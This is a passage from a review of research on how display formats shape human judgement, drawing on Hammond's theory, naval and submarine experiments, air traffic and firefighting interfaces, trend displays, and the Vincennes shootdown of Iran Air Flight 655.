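The icons induced more intuitive judgement than the numbers did, which supports the part of Hammond's theory that matters most to a display designer. Analysis also produced the pattern of errors that the theory predicts. The depth manipulation also changed how people judged, but not in the predicted pattern. Dunwoody and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the task and to satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough. If so, making a problem harder to calculate may reduce people's effort, which Hammond's list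 does not include, rather than change the way they think.

Contrary to Hammond's prediction, people who judged more analytically were more accurate whether or not analysis matched the task. The researchers suspected that their manipulations were too quantitative, so that all versions of the task rewarded calculation. This is plausible, since a task with numerical cues and a fixed rule for scoring threats always has an answer that somebody could work out. It also shows how hard the match prediction is to test, because researchers need both a task on which careful reasoning should do worse than a quick impression and an objective criterion for scoring it. Tasks with such a criterion tend to be ones that people can calculate. The highway researchers had the same problem with attractiveness, where the criterion turned out to be close to a sum.

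### When the picture does the arithmetic

Researchers have also studied whether the format fits the operation a person has to carry out. Christopher Wickens and his colleagues proposed the proximity compatibility principle, that displays should bring information together when a person has to combine it and keep it apart when the person needs each value separately. Designers usually bring information together with object displays, which show several readings as the dimensions of one shape.

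In *Variable Display Distributed Team Simulation*, Tang (2001) tried to combine this principle with Hammond's theory. The 251 participants played members of a naval team that had to judge how dangerous approaching aircraft were and choose one of seven responses, from ignoring an aircraft to defending against it. Staff members judged each aircraft from cues such as speed, direction and altitude. Team leaders received these judgments and, in some groups, the raw cues as well. Everyone learned a rule, practised with feedback and then worked with both a graphic display and a display of numbers and text. Some staff members had to add three cues, and others had to multiply three. The rest had nine cues in three groups and had to multiply the cues within each group, then add the results.

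The staff members' accuracy, as a correlation with the correct answers, was as follows:

| Rule | Graphic display | Numbers and text |
|---|---|---|
| Add three cues | .66 | .62 |
| Multiply three cues | .80 | .65 |
| Multiply within three groups, then add | .50 | .37 |

The graphic display helped least with addition. Tang's explanation is that the display showed the cues through the area of a shape, and area is a product. If two cues have values of 4 and 5, a rectangle with those sides has an area of 20, while values of 2 and 8 give an area of 16. Someone who has to multiply the cues can look for the bigger rectangle, but doing so misleads someone who has to add them, because 4 and 5 make 9 while 2 and 8 make 10.

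A rectangle could show the supervisor in the chemical plant how much heat the cooling water removes. That heat is proportional to the water's flow multiplied by its rise in temperature, so if those two quantities were the sides, she could judge the heat from the area without any calculation. A rectangle would be a poor way to show two signs of wear that should be added together, because its area is the product of its sides.

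Tang instead attributes the larger benefit on the nine-cue task to intuition, arguing that people fall back on it because nine cues are too many to calculate with, and that a graphic display suits it. This may be true, but Tang did not measure how intuitively people judged. On Hammond's list, the task's many cues favour intuition, but its multiplication and explicit rule favour analysis. The simpler account, that the picture spared people some of the multiplying, explains the results at least as well.

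The leaders' results show that graphics do not always help people combine information. Leaders who only had to add up their staff's verdicts were about equally accurate with either display, but much faster with text. The text display showed each staff member's verdict as a plain instruction such as "warn", while leaders had to decode the graphic version before they could use it.

Two other groups of leaders worked with both the verdicts and all nine cues, and graphics helped the second group much more than the first. On G, the lens model's measure of knowledge, the first group scored .66 with graphics and .59 with numbers, and the second scored .80 and .56. Leaders in both groups had the same job, but the first group's staff had applied the easier rule. Tang suggests that the leaders in the first group trusted the verdicts and paid less attention to the cues, so the format of the cues mattered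 less to them. Tang acknowledges having no direct evidence of what the leaders thought of their staff.

The experiment also excluded people who did not reach a minimum accuracy with each display. This was reasonable for studying people who had learned the task, but it removed anyone who did well with only one format. The results may therefore understate how much the format matters to beginners. They also do not establish which format is better in general. Tang cites a 1991 review by Schaubroeck and Muralidhar in which graphs did better than tables in some studies and worse in others.

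### Showing what is uncertain

A submarine officer has to find a vessel that he can hear but not see. Passive sonar picks up sound without sending any out, so it gives only the direction of a sound and the time it arrived. The officer needs the other vessel's course, speed and range, but a slow vessel nearby and a faster one further away can produce the same series of directions. Computer programs calculate possible solutions, which often differ, and the officer has to decide when he knows enough.

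Kirschenbaum and Arruda (1994), in *Effects of Graphic and Verbal Probability Information on Command Decision Making*, gave 16 experienced officers eight simulated problems of this kind, describing the uncertainty in words for half of them and graphically for the rest. The graphic version improved estimates of range, but only when the ocean was noisy and the system had modelled the sea conditions properly. In easier conditions, words worked just as well. The format made no reliable difference to the officers' confidence, so they could not tell from how confident they felt that a less helpful display had made their estimates worse.

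In *Visualizing Uncertainty*, Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2013) studied the decision to fire a torpedo. Fifteen officers who taught at the US Navy's submarine school each solved one problem with the alternative solutions listed in a table and another with the solutions drawn on maps and plots. Both displays gave the single best solution. The probability of a hit was .80 with the maps and plots and .62 with the table. Only the eight officers who taught subjects such as navigation benefited. Their probability of a hit with the maps and plots was .75, close to the .84 of the officers who taught tactics and regularly worked with this kind of problem.

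The researchers also asked the officers to talk aloud and counted remarks that went beyond what was on the screen, such as a range an officer had estimated in his head. These made up 31 per cent of remarks with the table and 27 per cent with the spatial display. Kirschenbaum and colleagues concluded that officers using the table had to build the picture mentally, and that specialists had practised this so often that they could manage with either format.

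That conclusion is sensible, but the accuracy result is weaker than it looks. Among 15 officers, the gap between hit rates of .80 and .62 amounts to about three torpedoes. The paper reports 37 results (27 hits and 10 misses), but 15 officers with two problems each should produce 30. An ordinary chi-squared test of the two hit rates with 37 results gives about 1.5, well below the 3.84 needed for significance, whereas the paper reports 6.5. One of the spatial display's plots also graded every possible solution, while the table listed only the most likely, so some of the display's benefit may come from the extra information.

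Other evidence suggests that less experienced people can gain from a well-chosen display. *Exploring Effects of Ecological Visual Analytics Interfaces on Experts' and Novices' Decision-Making* reports that new displays of air traffic conflicts improved novices' understanding and solutions. It attributes the benefits more to the display than to the user's expertise, so it gives less support to the idea that experts do equally well with any display.

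A picture does not always help. Kirschenbaum and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment by Mahan, Kirschenbaum, Jilg and Marino in which people predicted when a ship would arrive at a pier. The researchers showed the uncertainty as numbers, as a spatial display or as an animation that became larger or faster as the uncertainty grew. Under the most difficult conditions, only the animation improved people's predictions.

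Based on these experiments, Kirschenbaum and colleagues propose showing uncertainty in the same form as the thing a person is judging. That means a map for judging where something is, a display that unfolds in time for judging when something happens, and numerals for calculating. The proposal overlaps with Hammond's theory but makes a finer distinction. A spatial display and an animation look much alike on Hammond's list, because people take in both by eye and without a stated rule. If encouraging intuition were what mattered, both should have helped with the ship, but only the one that fitted the variable did.

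Under the proposal, a single job can also use different formats. A submarine officer computing the distance between two known points is working on a spatial problem, but the researchers expect him to do better with numbers. A designer therefore has to consider each question a supervisor uses the display to answer, rather than classify the whole job as spatial or numerical.

### Drivers and air traffic controllers

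Research on driving describes how people think in terms of modes of control, which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel distinguished by how far people plan ahead. In scrambled control they act almost at random, in opportunistic control they respond to whatever stands out at the moment, and in tactical control they follow a plan. These modes do not exactly match intuition and analysis, because an experienced driver can follow a well-rehearsed plan without much conscious thought.

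In *Does the Type of Visualization Influence the Mode of Cognitive Control*, Chauvin, Said and Langlois (2019) used a driving simulator to study an augmented-reality display that draws directions onto the driver's view of the road. They grouped the recordings from the car into three patterns and matched each pattern to a mode of control. The display helped drivers avoid scrambled control, but it promoted opportunistic control, in which drivers looked ahead more than in the scrambled mode but still not very far. An arrow overlaid on the road shows a driver what to do at the current junction but gives her little reason to think about the next one.

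A display like this could help a driver who would otherwise be lost and hinder one who would otherwise have planned the route. Its average effect on accuracy would depend on how many drivers of each kind a study included, so two studies of the same display could reach opposite conclusions about whether it helps.

Air traffic control allows a closer comparison of formats, because researchers can build two displays on the same mathematics. *How Do Visualization Choices Affect Human Decision-Making?* (Lyu, Borst and colleagues, 2025), a study from Delft University of Technology, compared two tools for keeping aircraft apart, the Highly Interactive Problem Solver and the Solution Space Diagram. Both show the limits on what a controller can safely do, but they draw them differently. People used the tools in simulated light and heavy traffic.

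With the Problem Solver, participants responded sooner, gave fewer commands and left smaller safety margins, especially in light traffic. Their actions varied more with the Solution Space Diagram, but they rated it more favourably, so a designer who relied on their opinions would have chosen it.

It is harder to say which display led to better work. Smaller margins spare aircraft long detours but leave less room for mistakes. A manager who scores controllers on efficiency would prefer the Problem Solver, but one who worries about rare failures might not. Lyu and colleagues add that in very complex traffic, success may depend more on whether controllers can change how they decide than on the details of the picture.

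This last result does not fit easily with the naval experiments, in which the format mattered most when conditions were hard. The reason may be that the tasks were hard in different ways. A noisy ocean makes one judgement more uncertain, and a good picture can help with that. Heavy traffic gives the controller more judgements to make, and she may have no time to study either picture closely.

### How people judge and how well they judge

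The format of a display can change both how people judge and how well they judge. The evidence that it changes how people judge comes mainly from the experiment with highway engineers and from Dunwoody and colleagues' experiment with icons and numbers, since both scored people's way of thinking. Chauvin and colleagues support this less directly. The evidence that format changes how well people judge comes largely from Tang and the submarine studies, which did not place people's judgement on a scale from intuition to analysis. The experiments do not establish that displays improve accuracy by changing how people think.

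Some ways of measuring would hide the difference completely. *Analyzing the take-over performance in an automated vehicle* sorted drivers who had to take back control from a car into classes, partly by how smoothly they drove. It interpreted one class, whose drivers braked abruptly and kept looking at a game after the car signaled them to take over, as showing scrambled or opportunistic control. That may describe those drivers fairly, but because smoothness helped define the classes, the same data cannot show that tactical thinking leads to smoother driving.

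The lens model equation separates two ways in which a format can raise accuracy. It can bring people's use of the cues closer to the correct rule, which G measures, or it can make their judgement more consistent. Among Tang's staff members with nine cues, G was .69 with the graphic display and .52 with numbers, while consistency was .74 and .77, so the graphic display improved their use of the cues but not their consistency. The highway formulas instead made judgement perfectly consistent. When Hammond and colleagues removed the effects of inconsistency and slips from the attractiveness results, 14 of the 21 engineers did better with the film strips or the bar graphs than with the formula. Chance would produce the same two in three if the engineers' knowledge were equally good in all three formats.

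A formula helps someone who knows what matters but applies that knowledge inconsistently, and a picture that suits the task helps someone who has trouble combining the cues correctly. A supervisor who is given a table instead of a graph will probably rely more on analysis. Whether she is right more often depends on which of these difficulties she had and whether anyone checks her calculations.

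## Which cues are shown, how many, and in what order

Designers can show the same readings as a table or a graph. They also decide which readings a supervisor sees, how many appear together and in what order. Hammond lists many overlapping cues shown at once as favouring intuition, and a few distinct cues shown one after another as favouring analysis.

Part of the reason is the number of comparisons. Checking whether three cues agree means comparing three pairs, but five cues make 10 pairs and twelve make 66. Nobody compares 66 pairs in 20 seconds, so a supervisor looking at twelve bars forms a general impression. If the cues carry overlapping information, she loses little by skipping some. When three distinct cues are shown on three pages, she has only one cue to explain at a time.

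### One cue against four

Suppose the supervisor in the chemical plant rates the cooling pump from 0 (sound) to 10 (failing). The temperatures at the top and bottom of the vessel suggest ratings of 2 and 3, the pressure 2, the temperature in the outlet pipe 3, and the pump's vibration 9. She takes the plain average, 3.8, concludes that the pump is slightly worn, and carries on.

If she checks instead, she asks why the vibration reading differs from the other four. Those four all follow the vessel's temperature, so the automatic controller may be masking a pump failure by compensating for it, as Bainbridge described. She therefore checks the cooling valve's position. If it is 90 per cent open instead of the usual 50, the pump is delivering too little water and the vibration reading is probably right. If it is at 50, she sends someone to see whether the vibration sensor has come loose.

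Better weights would only partly correct the average. If each reading has a typical error of 2 points and the errors are independent, the average of the four calm readings has a typical error of 1. But if those errors correlate at .8 because they share a source, the typical error is √(2² × (1 + 3 × .8)/4), or 1.84, so the average of the four is only slightly more accurate than a single reading. The best weighted average would give the vibration 46 per cent of the weight instead of 20, and the rating would rise to 5.5. That rating is still a compromise between a sound pump and a failing one, although the pump is probably one or the other.

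The four readings could also have agreed because each independently reflected the state of the pump, in which case averaging them would have been a good idea. The two kinds of agreement look the same on a screen. To tell them apart, she needs to know how the plant works and have a reason to think about it.

In a plant with many noisy sensors, most odd readings are false, and a supervisor who investigated all of them would have no time for anything else.

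### Nine cues at once or one by one

In *Effect of Simultaneous Versus Sequential Display of Visual Information on Decision Accuracy*, a Michigan State University dissertation, Elliott (1996) kept the cues the same and varied only whether they appeared all at once or one after another. The 537 students judged how threatening simulated aircraft were, on a seven-step scale like the one in Tang's naval task.

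The cues were configural, meaning they formed one visual pattern. A circle represented the aircraft. Its position showed the distance from base, its size showed the aircraft's size, and its colour showed a friend-or-foe signal. An arrow showed speed and direction, a dot inside the circle showed whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, and other marks showed the aircraft's altitude and its position relative to a civilian flight corridor. The ninth cue, the type of radar, was a series of beeps. The whole pattern appeared at once for 286 of the students. The other 251 saw the cues appear one at a time in a fixed order and stay on the screen.

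Each cue had a threat value of 0, 1 or 2. Eight of the cues formed four pairs, such as speed and direction, and each pair's score was the product of its two values. A fast aircraft (2) flying away from the base (0) therefore scored 0 for speed and direction. The correct total was the sum of the four pair scores plus twice the value of the friend-or-foe signal, so it ranged from 0 to 20. Students learned in words that a pair is safe if either of its cues is safe.

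A friendly aircraft with one threatening and one safe cue in every pair has a correct score of 0, so the student should ignore it. Someone who simply adds up the nine cues gets 8 out of a possible 18 and places it near the middle of the scale. Elliott called aircraft with such mixed pairs deceptive.

Published reviews recommended configural displays for combining information, but Elliott expected showing the cues one by one to work better in this task, because the rule required attention to each pair. She also predicted that short time limits, missing cues and misleading early cues would weaken this advantage, because they would disrupt careful reasoning but not judgments based on an overall impression.

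Accuracy was 6 minus the number of steps by which a student missed the correct answer:

| Aircraft | All cues at once | One by one |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.66 | 4.73 |
| 15 seconds to view | 4.90 | 4.93 |
| 10 seconds | 4.41 | 4.58 |
| 5 seconds | 4.67 | 4.69 |
| No cues missing | 4.66 | 4.79 |
| Two missing | 4.86 | 4.87 |
| Four missing | 4.46 | 4.54 |
| First cues agree with the rest | 4.65 | 4.77 |
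| First cues conflict with the rest | 4.67 | 4.70 |

The students who saw the cues one by one were slightly more accurate overall, even though they had less time to view them. Later cues were on the screen only briefly. If the cues came at even intervals, each was visible for 56 per cent of the time on average.

Students who saw the cues one by one did better on the deceptive aircraft. On the others, the two groups did equally well and the time limit made no difference, presumably because adding up the cues was good enough. This fits the averaging explanation well. However, the one-by-one display also showed the two cues of each pair back to back, which may have reminded students of the rule. A simultaneous display with each pair side by side might have helped just as much.

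The results fit the predictions about fragility much less well. Even with only 5 seconds, the one-by-one group did no worse than the other group, and its lead was largest at 10 seconds. Both groups were also less accurate with 10 seconds than with 5, which Elliott attributed to deceptive aircraft being unevenly spread across the time limits. The design made such unevenness likely because it had only one aircraft for each of the 18 combinations of time limit, missing cues and conflict. The students judged the same 18 aircraft ten times, which made the scores for each aircraft more precise, but each time limit still depended on only six aircraft.

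Elliott then compared the best and worst conditions and reported the crossover she had predicted. In the last two rounds, the one-by-one group scored higher than the simultaneous group in the best conditions (5.33 against 5.21) and lower in the worst (3.70 against 3.76). The interaction was statistically significant, but the gap of .06 in the worst conditions could easily be due to chance, and the comparison involved only one or two aircraft of each kind. The printed averages for the whole session put the simultaneous group ahead in both conditions, which contradicts the text. The experiment gives little reason to believe that an overall impression holds up better when conditions are poor.

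It also gives little direct evidence of how the students were thinking. Those who saw all the cues at once answered faster, as Hammond would expect of people judging intuitively, but this may be only because they did not have to wait for the ninth cue.

### What comes first

As predicted, conflict between early and late cues hurt the one-by-one group more. Its lead shrank from .12 to .03 when the first three cues pointed the opposite way from the rest. Elliott attributes this to anchoring, in which people form an impression from the first information they see and then adjust it too little. A supervisor who has read three reassuring pages may take a bad vibration reading on the fourth less seriously than if she had seen it first.

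Anchoring accounts for only a small part of the pattern, though. Students who saw all nine cues at once also rated aircraft as less threatening when the cues that other students saw first looked safe. Measured by variance, this shared effect was about twenty times as large as the extra effect of showing the cues one by one. The sequence always began with distance, corridor and size, which may have stood out more or seemed more important than the other cues. An experiment that varied the order between students would separate the effect of a cue's position from the effect of the cue itself.

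Late information can also get too much weight. Elliott cites work by Hogarth and Einhorn in which anchoring was more likely when people gave one judgement at the end than when they gave a new one after every cue. A supervisor who updates her opinion with each reading may therefore lean towards the latest, while one who reads a whole report before deciding may lean towards its first page. Putting the most important cue first would help the supervisor who reads the whole report, but not necessarily the one who updates with each reading.

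### When pilots have to look things up

Mosier, Sethi and colleagues (2007), in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, gave 93 regional airline pilots six scenarios. Unlike Elliott's students, the pilots could look for more evidence when the cues disagreed. In each scenario, they called up information until they could diagnose the problem and decide what to do.

When indicators conflicted, the pilots took longer, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. So they did not just average the conflicting readings. One likely reason is that cockpit instruments are usually reliable, so a disagreement between them suggests a fault that needs explaining. Mosier and colleagues argue that accurate diagnosis in such a cockpit depends on coherence, which here means finding and taking account of all the relevant information.

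Being hurried greatly impaired the pilots' search for information and the accuracy of their diagnoses. Hurried pilots searched less thoroughly and tended to miss relevant information. Conflicting information made the effect worse, and it required extra checking when the pilots had the least time for it.

The pilots' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, and those who looked at less information were more confident. Perhaps confident pilots stopped searching early, or perhaps those who searched further found more that didn't fit. Either way, feeling sure of a diagnosis doesn't show that a supervisor has looked at enough information. Whether the first information came from an automated system or another source affected none of the measures, though Mosier and colleagues had expected it to matter.

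People can also settle a conflict between cues by choosing which source to believe. *Development of a theoretical model of pilot decision making with conflicting information* cites research in which people tended to trust the more reliable or more transparent system, or to act on whichever source minimised risk. The paper also suggests that experienced pilots may know intuitively which source to trust. In the pump example, the supervisor might believe the vibration sensor because its readings have never been wrong before, and not look at the valve. This is quick and usually sensible, but it fails if the sensor has come loose.

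### Interfaces that show less

If people miss things because there is too much to search, a designer could show them less. In a 2010 doctoral thesis, *A reduced processing approach to decision support*, Perry tested this idea with fireground incident commanders, who direct firefighters at a fire. Perry built three interfaces around the features that expert commanders use. The "Analytical" interface demanded the most mental work, the "Quasianalytical" one less and the "Intuitive" one the least.

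In one version of the task, commanders had to choose the best entry point for rescuing a victim from a simulated burning building. Perry, Wiggins and colleagues (2012), in *Can reduced processing decision support interfaces improve the decision-making*, found that the less demanding interfaces led less experienced commanders to gather information much as experienced ones did, with both groups looking at the same amount of information, returning to it equally often and following similar patterns. But the less experienced commanders did not become more accurate, and the experienced ones performed better with every interface.

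An earlier paper, *Reduced processing decision support for competent firefighters* (Perry, Wiggins and colleagues, 2009), suggests why. The interfaces it tested shortened decision times, but experienced commanders seemed to choose more relevant features to look at. A beginner and an expert can each open six items, in a similar order and with the same number of second looks, and still end up with different evidence. In lens model terms, the beginner lacks knowledge of which cues matter (G), and making information easier to take in does not supply it.

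A researcher who had recorded only how the commanders searched would have wrongly concluded that the interfaces made beginners think like experts.

Perry, Wiggins and colleagues (2013), in *The application of reduced-processing decision support systems*, gave novices interfaces that differed in how much information they contained and how much control the user had over it. Some novices also received training. Even with training, their accuracy improved only when the interface restricted them to the most critical cues. According to Perry, the benefit also depended on feedback during training, so restricting the cues may not be enough by itself.

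The restricted interface worked because its designer had already made part of the novice's judgement by deciding which cues mattered. This is reasonable when experts agree on the critical cues and fires resemble those the experts had in mind. A harder test would use a fire in which one of the removed cues was decisive. Novices might then do worse than with the full display, and they would be unable to tell why.

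### Left out, hidden or overlooked

A supervisor can fail to use a cue for several reasons, and an accuracy score doesn't distinguish them. Suppose she misses the pump's vibration.

The designer may have left a cue, such as pump vibration, off the screen. The supervisor can then get it only by leaving the screen, for example by walking to the pump and listening, and she may not think to do this if she has never seen a vibration reading. Elliott's students had an advantage over her because they knew that some aircraft would have missing cues.

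If the reading is instead behind a menu, the supervisor has to suspect a problem before she looks for it, and looking takes time. Mosier's hurried pilots made decisions without some of the information they could have called up. Every extra step makes this more likely, so most supervisors may decide without the relevant data even when the system contains all of it.

A supervisor may miss a vibration reading even when it is on the display, because it is the ninth of twelve bars and she is looking at the temperatures. More data will not help her and may make the problem worse. She needs fewer competing bars, or a display that makes the vibration stand out.

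She may also see the reading but dismiss it because she doesn't know what it means. The inexperienced commanders had a similar problem, since they could reach the relevant features but were less likely to choose them. Training or a built-in explanation could help, but moving the bar to the top of the screen might only make her dismiss the reading sooner.

Different records can help a researcher tell these failures apart. A log of menu choices shows whether the supervisor opened the right page, and an eye tracker shows whether she looked at the bar, but neither shows whether she understood it. The statistical weights Elliott calculated for each cue are less informative here, because a weight near zero can mean that people never saw the cue or that they saw it and ignored it.

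### How many cues are enough

Elliott's experiment gives no evidence that showing fewer cues directly improves judgement. Students were more accurate with two cues missing (4.87) than with all nine (4.72), but fewer of the aircraft with two missing cues happened to be deceptive, and the difference disappeared when Elliott took this into account.

Removing a cue often does more harm than weighting it badly. Elliott cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes for this finding. Suppose, for example, that a pump's wear is the sum of four equally important, uncorrelated cues. If a supervisor gives one cue double weight, her ratings still correlate .94 with the true wear. If she never sees that cue, the correlation falls to .87. When the cues correlate .5 with one another, both mistakes matter much less, and the correlations with true wear rise to .99 and .97 respectively.

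A designer can remove one of several overlapping temperature readings while losing little information, and the screen becomes easier to read. Removing the pump's vibration reading would lose information that no other reading on the screen provides. Past data may not show this, because if the pump has rarely failed, its vibration has hardly varied, and the reading will appear to add almost nothing to a statistical model of normal operation. The designer has to consider which faults each reading would reveal, including faults that have not happened yet.

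The display should also show cues that change the meaning of other cues. The supervisor can learn little about the pump from the valve's position alone, but she needs it to judge whether a steady temperature is a good sign. If the display left it out as a minor reading, she would have four normal-looking numbers and no way to interpret them. Placing it next to the temperature would let her compare the two without having to remember the rule, much as Elliott's sequence put the two halves of each pair together.

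Perry's results favour showing beginners only a few critical cues on the first screen. Experienced supervisors are more likely to know when they need other readings. One screen could serve both groups if it named the remaining readings and let supervisors open them in a single step. A supervisor who saw only three figures would then at least know what she had not looked at. She would still need time and a reason to open the other readings, and the pilots' confidence suggests that how certain she feels is a poor guide to when she should.

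## Displays of change over time

A set of current readings shows only the present. To tell whether a reading is getting worse, a supervisor also needs the earlier ones, which she either remembers or finds on the screen. A trend display shows how a value has changed over time, or where it is heading.

### From three numbers to a line

Suppose a radar operator reads an aircraft's altitude as 11,000 feet, then 11,350 ten seconds later, and 11,700 ten seconds after that. If the screen shows only the latest figure, he has to remember the earlier ones and subtract to find that the aircraft climbed 350 feet in each interval. He then has to multiply by six to get a steady climb of 2,100 feet a minute. The arithmetic is easy, but he has to remember which figures belong to which aircraft while other people are talking to him. If he forgets the earlier figures, he cannot tell from 11,700 whether the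 aircraft is going up or down.

On a graph, the three readings form a rising line, so he sees the climb without remembering or subtracting anything. But he does not see the 2,100, and the steepness of the line depends on the scale. On a graph 10 centimetres high that covers 0 to 50,000 feet, a rise of 700 feet takes up 1.4 millimetres. If the graph covers only 11,000 to 12,000 feet, the same rise takes up 7 centimetres, and a routine climb looks dramatic.

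A history plot like this one also shows whether the aircraft levelled off or turned back earlier. But it needs space, and nobody can watch thirty graphs for thirty aircraft. An arrow beside the altitude figure takes up almost no space. It can point up or down, or come with a rate, but the designer has to choose the interval over which the computer calculates that rate. A short interval makes the arrow jumpy. If the radar rounds to the nearest 100 feet, the three readings become 11,000, 11,400 and 11,700, and the steady climb seems to slow from 2,400 to 1,800 feet a minute. With a long interval, the arrow responds late to changes. If the computer compares the present altitude with the altitude a minute ago, and the aircraft switches from climbing to descending at the same rate, the arrow keeps pointing up for the first 30 seconds of the descent.

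A predictive display extends the line into the future. At 2,100 feet a minute, the aircraft will reach 13,800 feet in one minute and 15,900 in two. The second forecast is wrong if the pilot has permission to climb only to 14,000 feet and levels off there. A computer cannot work that out from past altitudes. In the chemical plant, a straight-line forecast would dangerously overestimate the time left. The vessel's last temperature rise was 1.8 degrees in ten minutes, and at that rate it would reach 85 °C in 58 minutes. The supervisor actually had less than 40 minutes, because each rise was larger than the one before. A computer could allow for that growth, but then one bad reading would distort the whole forecast.

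### Patterns and quantities

Hammond distinguished two things people look for on a display, and the distinction helps explain what a line shows well. In pattern seeking, a person compares the display with a configuration they already know, such as the shape of a normal take-off. In functional-relation seeking, they ask how much one variable changes with another, such as how many feet the aircraft gains each minute. Hammond took his example of a functional relation from Hans Berliner, who wrote the first program to beat a world backgammon champion: "The warmer the weather, the lighter the clothing." This single relation covers every temperature and replaces a long list of rules about particular temperatures and garments.

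The distinction between seeking patterns and seeking functional relations is separate from the one between intuition and analysis. A supervisor can check a pattern slowly, feature by feature, or guess a rate in a second. According to Hammond, people seek patterns when a display is visually organised, when information arrives as a sequence of events like a story, or when they have to give a coherent explanation at once. They seek functional relations when the information lacks that organisation and they have to predict an amount. A trend line is visually organised and shows a sequence of events, so it should encourage people to look for a pattern even when their job is to predict an amount.

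Turning numbers into pictures is easier than turning pictures into numbers. Hammond describes a study he carried out with Cynthia Lusk and Thomas Stewart of expert meteorologists who forecast storms. Given six numbers describing a storm, the experts could readily sketch how it behaved over three periods. They found it much harder to look at images of storms and supply the numbers.

An expert can draw an acceptable picture from exact figures but cannot recover exact figures from a picture. Hammond's explanation is that patterns are coherent and easy to imagine, while complicated relations between quantities are not. Another possible explanation is that a sketch contains less information, since many sets of numbers fit the same drawing. On either explanation, a supervisor cannot easily recover figures that a designer has replaced with a line, so the display should keep the current value and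 its rate of change beside the line.

Experts can also see the same development and draw different conclusions. Hammond and Lusk (1991), in *Effects of Stress on Judgment and Decision Making In Dynamic Tasks*, summarise two studies of microbursts, which are sudden downdraughts from storms that endanger aircraft near the ground. When forecasters received exact values for the warning signs, their predictions agreed only modestly. When they watched storms develop, as they did at work, and had to judge the warning signs themselves, they agreed even less. On the sign they considered most important, agreement was close to zero. The forecasters read the basic data in much the same way but differed in what they inferred, so a clearer picture of each storm might not have made them agree much more. Half of them gave more extreme probabilities as more information came in.

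What people infer from a pattern depends on the patterns they have learned, which Hammond calls templates. Some templates are based on long experience that nobody can explain. Others make sense as a story, but nobody has checked them against the facts.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf with some 290 people on board. The crew believed that an F-14 fighter was descending towards them. The aircraft was an Airbus climbing normally on a scheduled flight to Dubai. Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, compared the crew's accounts with the ship's data tapes. Several crew members remembered altitudes that were far from the recorded ones:

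| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | What a crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 feet, the highest point |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 feet |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 feet |
| 12 | 12,370 | hearing that it had dropped 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 feet |

The tapes show that the aircraft climbed continuously from take-off until the missiles hit. In radio warnings, the ship's operators told the aircraft that it was at 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, and each figure matched the data. One officer noticed the altitude slowly rising, jumped up and said that this might be a commercial aircraft. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

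Later, the tactical information coordinator, a crew member who passed radar information to the senior officers, began to report that the altitude was falling. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report, the captain decided to fire. A rate arrow based on the previous minute would have been too slow to confirm or refute a dive that had just begun.

Altitude appeared as a number on a small readout at each console. Four large screens, each 42 inches square, showed the captain and his senior officers every aircraft's position, course and speed on a map, but could not show its current altitude. The captain was also fighting a gun battle with small Iranian boats and kept his screen on them. He relied on his air-defence adviser, who relied on the coordinator.

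One look at the readout would have shown the adviser a figure of around 12,000 feet, enough to contradict a report of 7,800. To see that the altitude was increasing, the adviser would have had to look twice and remember the first number. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, was not quite right when he wrote that a quick look would have shown the increase.

Fogarty never fully explained the false reports. He suggested that the coordinator may have called out only the distance, which others took for the altitude, or may have swapped the two numbers on his readout. In the last minute or so the distance fell from about 15 miles to 9 while the altitude rose from about 11,000 feet to 13,000, so someone who heard "twelve, eleven, ten" could have taken the numbers for thousands of feet. Medical officers whom Fogarty consulted suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the coordinator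 was convinced he was watching an attack and unconsciously distorted the data to fit. In Hammond's terms, he had a template for an attacking fighter and filled in the missing part of the pattern himself.

Some of the errors may have arisen afterwards. One man remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet at a distance of six miles. The airliner did pass through that height, but 33 seconds after the first missile struck it. Several others remembered a similar figure from before the launch, so they may have recalled a true reading but placed it at the wrong time. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later pointed out that the first official account given to the public repeated the mistake, describing the aircraft as diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet.

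A plot of altitude against distance would have kept the two numbers apart and preserved the order of events, but it is much less certain that it would have saved the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that altitude settled the matter, because the aircraft was heading straight for the ship, had not answered any warning and, in his view, could still have attacked from 13,000 feet. Crist thought that the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Fogarty thought that the captain might not have fired if he had used only the ship's data system. He recommended that the Navy reconsider the design of the large screens so they could show altitude, and Crowe suggested that they also show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

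### The display the Navy tried next

In response to the shootdown, the Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Morrison, Kelly and colleagues describe its prototype display in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (1996). The researchers had first tested experienced officers on existing equipment. The officers confused one aircraft's number with another's and sometimes remembered a climbing aircraft as descending. An earlier analysis had found that 87 per cent of the exchanges in which such officers assessed a situation involved matching events to ones they had met before. The designers therefore built most of the display for people who look for patterns, and turned numbers into graphics where they could.

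The main trend display was a side view that plotted an aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship. When an officer selected an aircraft, the display replayed its path so far. It also drew the areas that the aircraft's and the ship's weapons could reach, so the officer could see whether either could hit the other. An arrow beside the altitude figure showed whether the aircraft was climbing, level or descending. A timeline below the side view showed which actions the officers had taken and which were due. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of the aircraft.

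Eight expert teams each worked through four crowded and ambiguous scenarios, two with their usual displays and two with the prototype added. With the prototype, they identified significantly more of the critical contacts (aircraft or vessels) early and midway through a scenario. By the end there was no difference, perhaps because the critical contacts had become obvious. The teams were also more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats when they had the prototype.

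Teams using the prototype spent less of their clarifying talk on speed and altitude, which is the result most relevant to the *Vincennes*. They asked just as often where an aircraft was on the map, and the prototype gave them little help with that. This suggests that the new displays reduced the questions about speed and altitude, since general enthusiasm for new equipment should have reduced both kinds.

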